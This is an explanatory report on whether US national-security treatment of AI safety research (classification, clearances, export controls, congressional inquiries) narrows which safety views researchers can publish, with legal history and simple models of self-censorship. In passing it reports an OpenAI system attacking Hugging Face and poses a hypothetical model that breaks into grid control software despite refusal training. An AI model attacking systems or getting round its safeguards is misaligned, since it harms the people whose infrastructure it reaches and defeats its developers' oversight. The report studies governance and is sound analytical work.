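# Does treating AI safety research as a national-security matter restrict which safety views can be voiced?

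## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Governments, especially the US government, now handle part of this research as a matter of national security. They test unreleased models in classified settings, restrict which foreigners may work with them, and choose which results to publish. Security scholars call such a change securitisation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, uses the word to mean recasting an issue as a threat urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. Those measures may well keep dangerous knowledge from people who would use it. This report asks whether they also change which opinions about AI risk a researcher can publish and defend. Showing that the secrecy was justified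 would not answer that question.

Suppose a government laboratory tests a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). The model finds a working way to break into the control software of a power grid, although its developer had trained it to refuse such tasks. One of the testers concludes that companies should stop building models like this. The government could withhold the steps of the attack, the fact that the model failed the test, or both. It could also penalise the tester for saying that companies should stop, by ending her access or funding.

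The steps of the attack are a *detail*, meaning how something is done. The failed test is a *finding*, meaning what a test showed. The tester's conclusion is an *opinion*, meaning what a person thinks should be done.

Withholding the detail is easy to defend. A column in Semafor on federal guidelines for AI testing treats knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities as something a government would want to keep private, and few safety researchers of any persuasion would ask for working attack instructions to be published. Withholding the finding does more harm. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at a research group that studies the social consequences of AI, complains in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that when a government keeps its evaluations to itself, the public cannot judge whether the tests were good or even relevant. Penalising the opinion protects no secret, since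 a view such as "companies should stop" contains nothing an attacker could use.

In practice, findings, details and opinions are hard to separate. Someone who announces that a model can break into grid software is reporting a finding, but is also telling attackers that it can be done, which is a kind of detail. And a person who may not cite a finding can still state the opinion that rests on it, but she cannot defend it without her best evidence, which in a scientific argument is close to losing.

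That is why a restriction on detail or findings can affect which opinions people voice even when no official cares what they think. A restriction has a *viewpoint effect* when it reduces public expression of one safety view more than of rival views, whether or not anyone intended it. A *chilling effect* occurs when people withhold lawful speech for fear of punishment or of losing funding, status or access. A new rule that frightens everyone into saying less, and reduces expression of all views equally, has a chilling effect but no viewpoint effect.

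### Five safety views

A safety view is a position on what makes AI dangerous or what to do about it. Five recur in the debate, and many people hold more than one.

*Misuse by hostile actors.* On this view, the danger is that criminals, terrorists or enemy states would use a capable model for cyberattacks or weapons. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, comes closest to holding this view. The attribution is loose, since a mandate to test for a risk is not quite a belief about it. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five large developers to test models for national-security risks, in some cases with the models' safeguards reduced. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its British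 counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.

The *loss of control* view is that AI systems may come to pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that people may then be unable to correct or stop them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, holds this view.

One view of AI safety is that the serious harm is to groups or society, through discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and power held by a few, and that much of it is already happening. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has argued this and has criticised talk of hypothetical superintelligence for drawing attention away from these harms.

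One safety view is that developers should pause or slow down building more capable systems until they know how to make them safe. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause.

*Cooperation with China.* The United States and China should work together on AI safety, because neither can contain the risk alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has signed joint statements with Chinese scientists about what AI systems must never do.

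Misuse, loss of control and social harm are claims about where the danger lies, while slowing and cooperation are claims about remedies. One researcher can hold both kinds of view, which makes it harder to count which views are restricted. For example, a researcher may favour a slowdown because she fears misuse. A penalty on calls for a slowdown would then affect her too, even though security agencies find her view of the danger the most agreeable.

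### The tools, and whom they bind

**Classification** is an official decision that only authorised people may see certain information, because its release would damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) gives this power to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, at least two of which could easily cover AI testing: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

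For researchers, the most important condition for classification is ownership. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A professor who tests a public model with her university's own money normally produces no such information. Work by a federal contractor or grantee is more likely to qualify. Contractors or grantees who find information they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Nuclear weapons are the major exception, because US law treats information about them, called *Restricted Data*, as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

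Under the order, when only a small part of a document is secret, officials should also, whenever practicable, move that part into a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate. An agency could therefore publish the finding that a model failed a test but keep details such as the steps of the attack secret. But officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the items separately do not. An agency's own survey of public attack techniques could become secret this way.

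**A security clearance** is an official finding that a person may be given classified information. The Congressional Research Service, the non-partisan research staff of the US Congress, describes the procedure in *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Only a federal agency can grant a clearance, usually after a background investigation. An agency must also sponsor the applicant for work that requires access to classified information, so people cannot apply on their own. Applicants must be US citizens, with narrow exceptions. Investigators check the applicant's history for evidence of loyalty, discretion, sound judgment and freedom from conflicting allegiances. To see any particular classified information, a clearance holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and show a "need to know" it.

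Clearances bind officials, members of the armed forces and contractors, including company staff who do classified work for the government. People who have held certain clearances must submit their writings to the government before publishing them, even after they leave the job. This duty is called *prepublication review*. Academics are mostly affected by not having a clearance. An independent scientist who doubts a classified test result cannot get a clearance to check it unless an agency wants her to.

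**An export control** is a licence requirement on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains that the American system, whose statutes include the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act, covers military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use technology.

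A **deemed export** is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that this can happen without any equipment leaving the building. The rule does not cover releases to citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees. The *fundamental research exclusion* also exempts research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* still lists universities and high-technology research firms among the typical licence users.

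The exclusion protects company researchers less than academics because it does not cover work that a firm intends to keep private. Export controls can also restrict some of a firm's own staff based on nationality. According to RUSI, a US directive of June 2026 required the AI developer Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The Commerce Department ended that directive on 30 June, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

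**A congressional inquiry** is an attempt by a committee or member of Congress to obtain documents, answers or testimony. A committee must stay within its jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) describes the power to investigate as very broad. It also lists political purposes among the ordinary aims of oversight, such as gaining favourable publicity for lawmakers and answering critics of a programme they favour. A member who does not chair a committee can write to anyone to ask for cooperation but cannot compel it.

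A congressional committee needs a subpoena to compel someone to cooperate. Under House rules, a committee may subpoena any person or entity in the United States, public or private. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena on their own authority, while nearly all Senate committees require the consent of the senior member of the minority party. The recipient keeps her constitutional rights, including free speech, but she generally cannot ask a court to strike down the subpoena in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), she must first refuse to comply, risk prosecution for contempt or a civil suit, and raise her objections in that proceeding.

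An inquiry can start from a pamphlet or a grant, without any secret information being involved. It can therefore reach a professor who works with a public model and has no federal money, even though classification and export controls mostly don't affect that professor. Investigators may also examine whether the target has complied with some other law, such as, for advocacy groups, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political or public-relations work in the United States for a foreign principal to register.

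### What would count as evidence

The tools apply to some researchers and not others, so we can in principle compare the two groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 researchers, and a new restriction applies to only one. In each group, 40 people publicly argue for slowing development and another 40 publicly argue that misuse is the main danger. A year later, 20 people in the restricted group argue for slowing development and 35 argue that misuse is the main danger, compared with 35 and 38 in the other group.

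Among the restricted researchers, the number arguing for a slowdown fell by 20 and the number raising misuse fell by 5, a difference of 15. In the other group the numbers fell by 5 and 2, a difference of 3, perhaps because the idea of slowing down was becoming less popular anyway. The restriction might explain the remaining 12, but researchers also choose their employers. If people who favour a slowdown avoid or leave laboratories that do classified work, the count there will fall even if nobody has stopped voicing that view.

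Nobody has data this clean, so the answer has to rest partly on weaker signs of restriction. One would be reviewers passing a paper that ends with a call for better defences but delaying a paper with the same technical content that ends with a call to stop. Another would be if people's opinions predicted who loses clearances, grants or access, or who receives letters from Congress, better than their handling of secrets did. A third would be a gap between what researchers say in anonymous surveys and what they put their names to, provided the gap is wider for one view than for the others.

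It would count against a viewpoint effect if attack steps disappeared from print while the findings and the arguments about them continued, because the restriction would then be doing what its defenders claim. A decline would also count against a viewpoint effect if it affected all five views equally, began before the restriction, or appeared equally in countries without it. The same is true if people who hold the supposedly disfavoured view say so loudly and keep their access.

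Official attention can also promote a view. If government interest brings the misuse view new money and a bigger audience, and nobody else says less than before, that is not a viewpoint effect as defined here. It still matters to people who hold other views, because they now get a smaller share of the attention.

Silence is hard to count. There is no record of a paper that someone decided not to write, and a person who keeps quiet out of fear has the same reason not to tell a surveyor. Someone who stops arguing for a pause may simply have changed her mind. The government's tools are also hard to observe. Under Obama's order, an agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is classified. Informal contacts and voluntary requests make up most of a congressional investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the public seldom sees them.

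The main rival explanation is commercial confidentiality, because AI companies have their own reasons to keep test results and staff opinions out of print. An engineer who says nothing about a failed test may be worried about her security clearance or her contract with her employer, and an outsider cannot tell which. Comparing company staff with academics will not separate the two explanations, since academics face neither pressure. Comparing the same company's staff before and after a government tool takes effect would help more, as long as the company did not tighten its own rules in the same months.

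## Theory: how security treatment could favour some safety views over others

The tools just described could affect some safety views more than others even if the officials using them don't care what any researcher thinks about AI. Political scientists have a theory about an earlier step, when someone in power declares an issue to be a matter of security.

### Securitisation theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it, political issues normally go through ordinary debate and procedure. A *securitising move* is an attempt to take an issue out of that process by presenting it as an urgent threat to survival. The speaker, usually a minister or someone else with authority, claims that the state, or something else with a right to exist,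 is in danger and that normal rules cannot save it. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim.

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) described declaring a security threat as a speech act, because saying the word "security" does something, much as making a promise does. An official who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" the danger. The reasoning is that if the state may not survive, every other question can wait. An opponent who asks whether a measure is fair or worthwhile can then be put off, even if she has a good point. Wæver also warned that people in power can use such declarations to gain control of an issue. The theory concerns what the declaration does and leaves open whether the threat is real.

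The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, argues that there is no clear test for whether an audience has accepted a security claim. It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got Parliament's formal agreement. The review also covers scholars who reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and study routine practices instead. Their version fits AI better, because clearance forms and export licences are routine instruments that can be used without declaring an emergency.

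Security treatment could favour the safety views that best fit the language of security. Wæver observed that this language brings to mind threat and defence, with an important role for the state. Misuse by hostile actors fits easily. Harm to groups fits badly, because a state that uses AI for surveillance is itself the source of the danger. Cooperation with China would mean working with a rival, and a call to slow down can sound like a call to disarm. Loss of control is harder to place because it involves no foreign enemy, though a model that breaks into computers can be seen as the attacker. Wæver was not writing about AI, so applying his observation to these views is extrapolation.

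Studies in this tradition also tend to examine what powerful people say. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) used 25 speech acts to study how the United States came to frame AI as a security issue, but such a collection cannot include researchers who kept quiet. Lene Hansen, who works within the tradition, has objected that attention to powerful speakers may help to silence the people most exposed to harm. The theory needs intermediate steps to explain how an official's declaration could lead a researcher to stay silent, and there are at least four plausible routes.

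### Who gets access

When an agency chooses who may test an unreleased model or read a classified result, it will tend to prefer people who already hold clearances and have worked with it before. If researchers who favour slowing AI development are less likely to want such work, or less likely to get it, they will make up a smaller share of the group with access than of the field. Officials consult this group because its members know the most, and then appoint people they have already met. After a few rounds of appointments, hardly any recognised experts would favour a slowdown, and an outsider could easily conclude that expertise leads people to reject the idea.

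In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, Anton Leicht expects this process to reinforce itself. He argues that once agencies classify the important information, they can keep claiming that only they have the insight and security standards to make the next decision. Outsiders would need that information to show that the agencies are wrong.

This route favours some views over others only if people's access is correlated with their opinions. An agency that chose people purely for technical skill might end up with a representative range of the field's views. Outsiders also sometimes get access. For example, METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety organisations, investigated what went wrong at OpenAI after its AI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Leicht, people who worry about AI safety were glad of this, and many would have felt much worse about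 an intelligence agency investigating.

### Evidence that only one side can use

Suppose an official announces that classified tests show a model is safe enough to release. A critic without a clearance who opposes the release can reply only that she has not seen the tests, which sounds weak even when it is a valid reply. A critic with a clearance may be in a worse position. She may have read a result that contradicts the official's claim, but she risks losing her clearance, and perhaps prosecution, if she mentions it. The agency can declassify whichever results it likes.

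Which safety views this kind of secrecy favours depends on the government's existing aims, because the public hears more of the evidence that supports those aims. A government that wants rapid deployment will be tempted to release reassuring results, which hurts people who argue for slowing down. A government that wants more power over developers has a reason to release alarming results, which helps people who worry about misuse.

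### Mandates and money

A minister gives a testing body a list of risks, say cyberattacks and biological weapons. The staff build tests for those risks because the minister will ask about them, and grant programmes copy the list. A researcher who studies discrimination finds no funding category for her work, so she rewrites her proposal around security or looks for money elsewhere. Some years later, there are hundreds of measurements of cyber risk and few of discrimination. An official who asks which danger has better evidence will correctly be told that cyber risk does, partly because it was on the original list.

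Funders can shift attention towards misuse without suppressing other views, and the shift may not involve a viewpoint effect at all. If a funder with ten grants adds five more for misuse, the other views lose some of their share of attention, but their holders can publish as much as before. If the funder instead moves five of the existing ten grants to misuse, five other projects disappear, along with the papers they would have produced. The American and British testing bodies, which both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, are the obvious place to look for this kind of reallocation.

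### Self-censorship under vague rules

A researcher with an article to publish weighs what publishing is worth to her against what it might cost. In the simplest version she speaks if

*V* > *p* × *L*

where *V* is the value she puts on speaking, *p* is the chance of punishment as she sees it, and *L* is the loss she would suffer. Dividing by *L* gives *V*/*L*, the highest risk she will tolerate. If losing her clearance would be 20 times as bad as publishing would be good, her tolerable risk is 5%. She publishes if she thinks the risk is 2% and keeps quiet if she thinks it is 7%.

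Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people hold one view and 100 hold another. In each group, tolerable risk ranges evenly from 0 to 10%. People think voicing the first view carries a 2% risk, so the 80 holders whose tolerable risk is above 2% speak. They think voicing the second carries a 7% risk, so only 30 of its holders speak. A journalist who counts published opinions finds 73% for the first view and 27% for the second, although the field is evenly split.

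The formula uses only the risk people believe they face, so the actual risk could be zero for both views. Vague rules therefore matter, because a researcher who cannot tell what is allowed has to guess the risk, and a rumour about one colleague may be enough to raise her guess from 2% to 7%. If everyone guessed 7% for both views, 30 people would speak on each side, which would be a severe chilling effect with no viewpoint effect.

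Heavier penalties make the imbalance worse. If the loss doubles, the risk people will tolerate ranges only from 0 to 5%. If the perceived risks stay the same, 60 holders of the view that is safer to voice still speak, but no holders of the other view do.

The example assumes that both groups care equally about speaking, which is doubtful. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to say so. If holders of the riskier view valued speaking three and a half times as much, they would tolerate risks ranging from 0 to 35%, and 80 of them would speak despite the 7% risk. Fear may therefore silence people with mild doubts more than people with extreme ones. Surveys of scientists under security scrutiny can replace some of these invented figures with measured ones.

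### The argument that security talk has changed what "safety" means

In all four routes, the meaning of "safety" stays fixed while people argue about it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute dispute this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and AI-safety organisations have used an arms race and existential risk to justify replacing a strict idea of safety with a loose one.

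The strict idea comes from engineering. Before anyone can say whether a reactor is safe, someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of formal risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people normally accept in everyday life. Engineers can then check whether a plant stays under the limit. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much to accept.

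No society has agreed on such a limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers and safety groups have used their own judgement instead. The vocabulary has also changed, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". In engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set the target a system should meet, when a safety case should show that the system meets a limit set elsewhere. A military buyer who sees the familiar term may overestimate how much assurance it provides. Company secrecy about the model and military classification of its use make this mistake harder for outsiders to catch.

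The point about limits holds up well, because however capable a model is, nobody can test a promise that it will not cause a "catastrophe" until someone defines the word and attaches a number. Their dismissal of the nuclear comparison is less convincing now. In 2025 they argued that AI is a support function and not itself a weapon, but Leicht, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, calls Anthropic's leading systems cyberweapons that could undermine critical infrastructure. "Weapon" may be too strong a word, but the capability is no longer speculative.

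Their history also seems slightly oversimplified. Starr, their example of a modest technologist, worked on commercial nuclear power after the Manhattan Project, so he had a professional interest in the industry for which he recommended a limit, though recommending a limit is still different from imposing one.

A more serious problem is that they use "AI safety" to cover very different views. For the arms-race reasoning they cite, among other sources, an article on keeping America's AI advantage by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger. Criticising that article is fair. But the signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause also count as AI-safety advocates, and they wanted nearly the opposite of faster adoption.

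Khlaaf and Myers West blame companies and advocacy groups and do not claim that the state silences anyone. Their account resembles the route through mandates, with the companies writing the list. If they are right, people who want the old engineering standards can publish freely and still fail to persuade officials, because officials think they already have safety.

### The case for withholding research

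Some research helps attackers more than defenders, and researchers were arguing about this well before governments took much interest. In 2018 a report led by Miles Brundage on the malicious use of AI suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication. The next year OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University published their own replication to show that holding it back was futile.

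Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out when withholding research helps. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the danger and a fix exists that can spread easily.

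Disclosing software flaws does well by this measure, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Disclosing research on viruses can do badly, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. A 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one also did badly, since the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish the result soon, and argued that a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

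This is a good argument for withholding detail, whatever the author's opinions. The steps of an attack are equally useful to a criminal whether the author wants better defences or a halt. The argument gives less support to withholding findings, because Shevlane and Dafoe count sounding the alarm as a benefit of publication. It also covers only security. They explicitly set aside other benefits of openness, including greater civilian control of science, which is a large part of what is at stake when governments test AI in secret.

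Computer-security researchers have a tradition of distrusting secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but object to relying on this because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. The usual compromise is to tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a delay that leaves time for a fix. If an AI weakness has no fix, though, the delay has no natural end, and researchers who meant to withhold only the details for a while could end up withholding the finding itself permanently.

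### The case that security framing wins a hearing

Securitisation also brings attention and resources, so advocates might want it. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of the theory would like governments to securitise climate change for this reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, does something similar for AI by treating loss of control as a national-security problem alongside terrorism and rivalry between states. It might well reach defence officials who would never read a machine-learning paper.

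Leicht thinks AI's national-security risks are real and that it is good to take them seriously. His examples from 2026 suggest that security concerns can persuade people whom other arguments had not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. CAISI, which had seemed close to shutting down, regained a role. When the investor David Sacks opposed an order on AI and cybersecurity, he won only a brief delay and a shorter government review of new models.

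But Leicht doubts that officials will keep listening to outsiders. If control keeps moving to the intelligence agencies, he expects outsiders who want to discuss a future model's risks to find White House officials in security meetings they can't join. Officials can take up a concern and then exclude the people who raised it. His examples also come mostly from cybersecurity, and they don't show officials listening to calls for a slowdown, complaints about discrimination or proposals to work with China.

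### What each account predicts

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People with access hold a narrower range of views than the field, and the range narrows over time | Agencies keep giving access to open critics |
| Secret evidence | Agencies mostly release results that support their existing policy | Agencies release results that embarrass them |
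| Mandates and money | Work on unlisted risks shrinks after the list changes, though nobody faces punishment | Work on listed risks grows and other work holds steady |
| Self-censorship | Some views are much commoner in anonymous surveys than in print, and clearer rules narrow the gap | The gap is the same for every view |
| Changed meaning of "safety" | Critics publish freely, but officials accept general capability tests as proof of safety | Governments set numerical limits after public debate |
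| Justified withholding | Attack methods disappear from print while findings and opinions remain | Findings of no use to an attacker also stay secret |
| Amplification | Misuse and loss of control gain attention, and holders of other views say as much as before | The gain fades, or other views decline as it grows |

The accounts' predictions differ most for concern about loss of control. Amplification predicts that people will voice it more. The accounts based on access and mandates predict a decline unless its advocates can present it as a security threat, and self-censorship could produce an increase or a decline, depending on how strongly the advocates feel. Support for slowing development and support for cooperating with China are less useful for telling the accounts apart, because none predicts that security treatment will help either view, and a decline in both would fit several accounts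 equally well.

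## Legal texts: what the law lets the government restrict

A researcher who keeps quiet out of fear may be overestimating what officials can legally do to her. Their power depends largely on whether she has ever held a security clearance. If she hasn't, officials who want to stop her must find a statute that covers her work and defend the restriction in court. If she has, she has signed agreements that courts enforce strictly, and an agency can end her access without convincing a judge that the decision was right.

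### Secrecy that reaches private citizens

The harshest secrecy law for people outside government concerns nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials remove it, which they do under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* when they judge that publication carries no "undue risk" to the common defence. The definition therefore covers a bomb design that a physicist works out at home from library books, even if no official has ever seen her notes.

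Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. If the person only had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the data that way, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully.

Opinions on nuclear policy fall outside the definition, and so does nearly all AI safety work. But an AI researcher could produce Restricted Data unintentionally. If she tests a public model's safeguards by asking for a nuclear weapon design and the model gives a correct answer, the transcript may well qualify. Reporting that the safeguards failed would carry much less legal risk than publishing what the model wrote.

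Congress has passed nothing like this for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) find no standing authority to classify private AI research. They expect an agency would need explicit authorization from Congress, because the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine stops agencies from reading very large powers into vague statutes.

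The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when someone applies for a patent. Patent examiners screen every application and refer sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure "might be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who wilfully disobeys risks up to two years in prison. In peacetime the order lapses after a year unless the government renews it, and in 2017 nearly 5,800 orders were in force. An AI company that tried to patent a new way of monitoring models could in principle receive such an order. The Act doesn't affect a researcher who publishes a paper without applying for a patent, or someone who calls for a halt to AI development, since that involves no patent application.

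### The limits on classification

Ordinary classification is much more likely to cover AI test results, but only if the government owns or controls them or someone produced them for it. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An agency could not, for example, lawfully classify a failed safety test to spare the model's developer embarrassment. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", and they must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about whether it needs classifying.

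These limits are hard for outsiders to enforce. The rule about significant doubt creates no right that a court can review. People with authorised access to a secret may challenge its classification, and agencies must give them an impartial review, protect them from retribution and allow an appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can't use this process. They can request a record under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may classify a previously undisclosed record after the request arrives, as long as a senior official is personally involved.

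The exemption for basic research also depends heavily on the word "clearly". A study of how models escape monitoring is basic science, but it also concerns the vulnerabilities of systems, a category that officials may classify, so an official could defend either reading. Classification normally lasts ten years and can last 25, so a finding about a 2026 model might become public a decade after anyone last used it.

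Classified AI findings are likely to become more common. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that an executive order of June 2026 directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) will use it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026) reports that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Because the benchmark is classified, the public may never learn how a released model scored.

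### Research meant for publication

National Security Decision Directive 189 is the main policy protecting open science. Ronald Reagan signed it in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting technology from American universities. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the agency must classify it. Otherwise the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, unless a statute provides for it.

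The directive requires agencies to either classify a project or leave it unrestricted. This helps researchers whose conclusions are unwelcome, because an official who dislikes a paper can't restrict it without identifying information in it that needs protecting. But the directive is a presidential policy, so a later president can replace it and Congress can pass laws that override it.

The Commerce Department's export rules similarly exempt information that anyone can obtain and pass on, through a journal, a website or an open conference. They also exempt a manuscript that its author sends to a foreign co-author or editor in order to publish it. Unpublished results of fundamental research are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A university team that lets a sponsor veto its papers can therefore lose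 this exemption, though a sponsor may still check a draft to protect patents or its own confidential data.

Deemed exports matter mostly for work that falls outside these exemptions. Controlled "technology" roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and showing a foreign colleague a screen or answering his question can count as releasing it. In a company that works with controlled technology, he may therefore need a licence to attend a technical meeting. He doesn't need one to hear a colleague argue that the company should stop, but if he has missed the technical discussions, he will find it harder to judge whether she is right.

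### *The Progressive* and the test for stopping publication

A *prior restraint* is an order that stops someone from publishing, rather than a punishment afterwards. American courts have presumed such orders unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw on that case for their test, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, so the exact standard is less settled than they suggest, but any version would be hard to meet.

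The government met that standard once, in the view of one district judge. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to classified information and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. He and his editors believed that talk of a nuclear "secret" kept citizens out of decisions about weapons. The magazine sent material to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. The department replied that the material contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite the article without that data. The editors refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

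Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March 1979, after hearing both sides, that barred *The Progressive* from disclosing "any restricted data contained in the article" on the H-bomb (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The editors argued that everything in the article was already in the public domain. Warren had hoped for a compromise because he feared a ruling that "may well establish a dangerous precedent" (quoted in Press, 1979, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*). The editors would not negotiate over press freedom, and he granted a longer injunction later that month.

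Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers in two ways. Those documents were historical, while Morland's article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although Warren accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. The government also had a statute that specifically protected this kind of information, whereas in 1971 it had no such statute. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody to exercise free speech. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

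No higher court decided whether he was right. While the appeal was pending, another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November and that the district court's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. That precedent is only persuasive, because a district court's ruling does not bind other courts.

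Warren's order restricted detail but left Morland free to say that nuclear secrecy was harmful. Morland needed the detail, though, because he claimed that no real secret was left, and the obvious way to prove it was to print the supposed secret. Nobody who defended nuclear secrecy needed to print a bomb design, so for about six months the order burdened his side of the argument more than the other, although Warren gave no sign of wanting that. The same could happen to an AI researcher who believes that a model's safeguards are worthless and can prove it only by showing how to break them.

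### Code as speech

An AI safety paper often comes with code, so it matters whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers software. The leading cases concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. (Mark and Scher mistakenly describe it as a tool for finding flaws in software.) The government then treated encryption as a munition, so Bernstein needed a licence to put his code online. He complained that he could not teach his own method, discuss it at conferences or publish it.

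A district court agreed in 1996 that Bernstein's source code was speech. Three years later, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* set no binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

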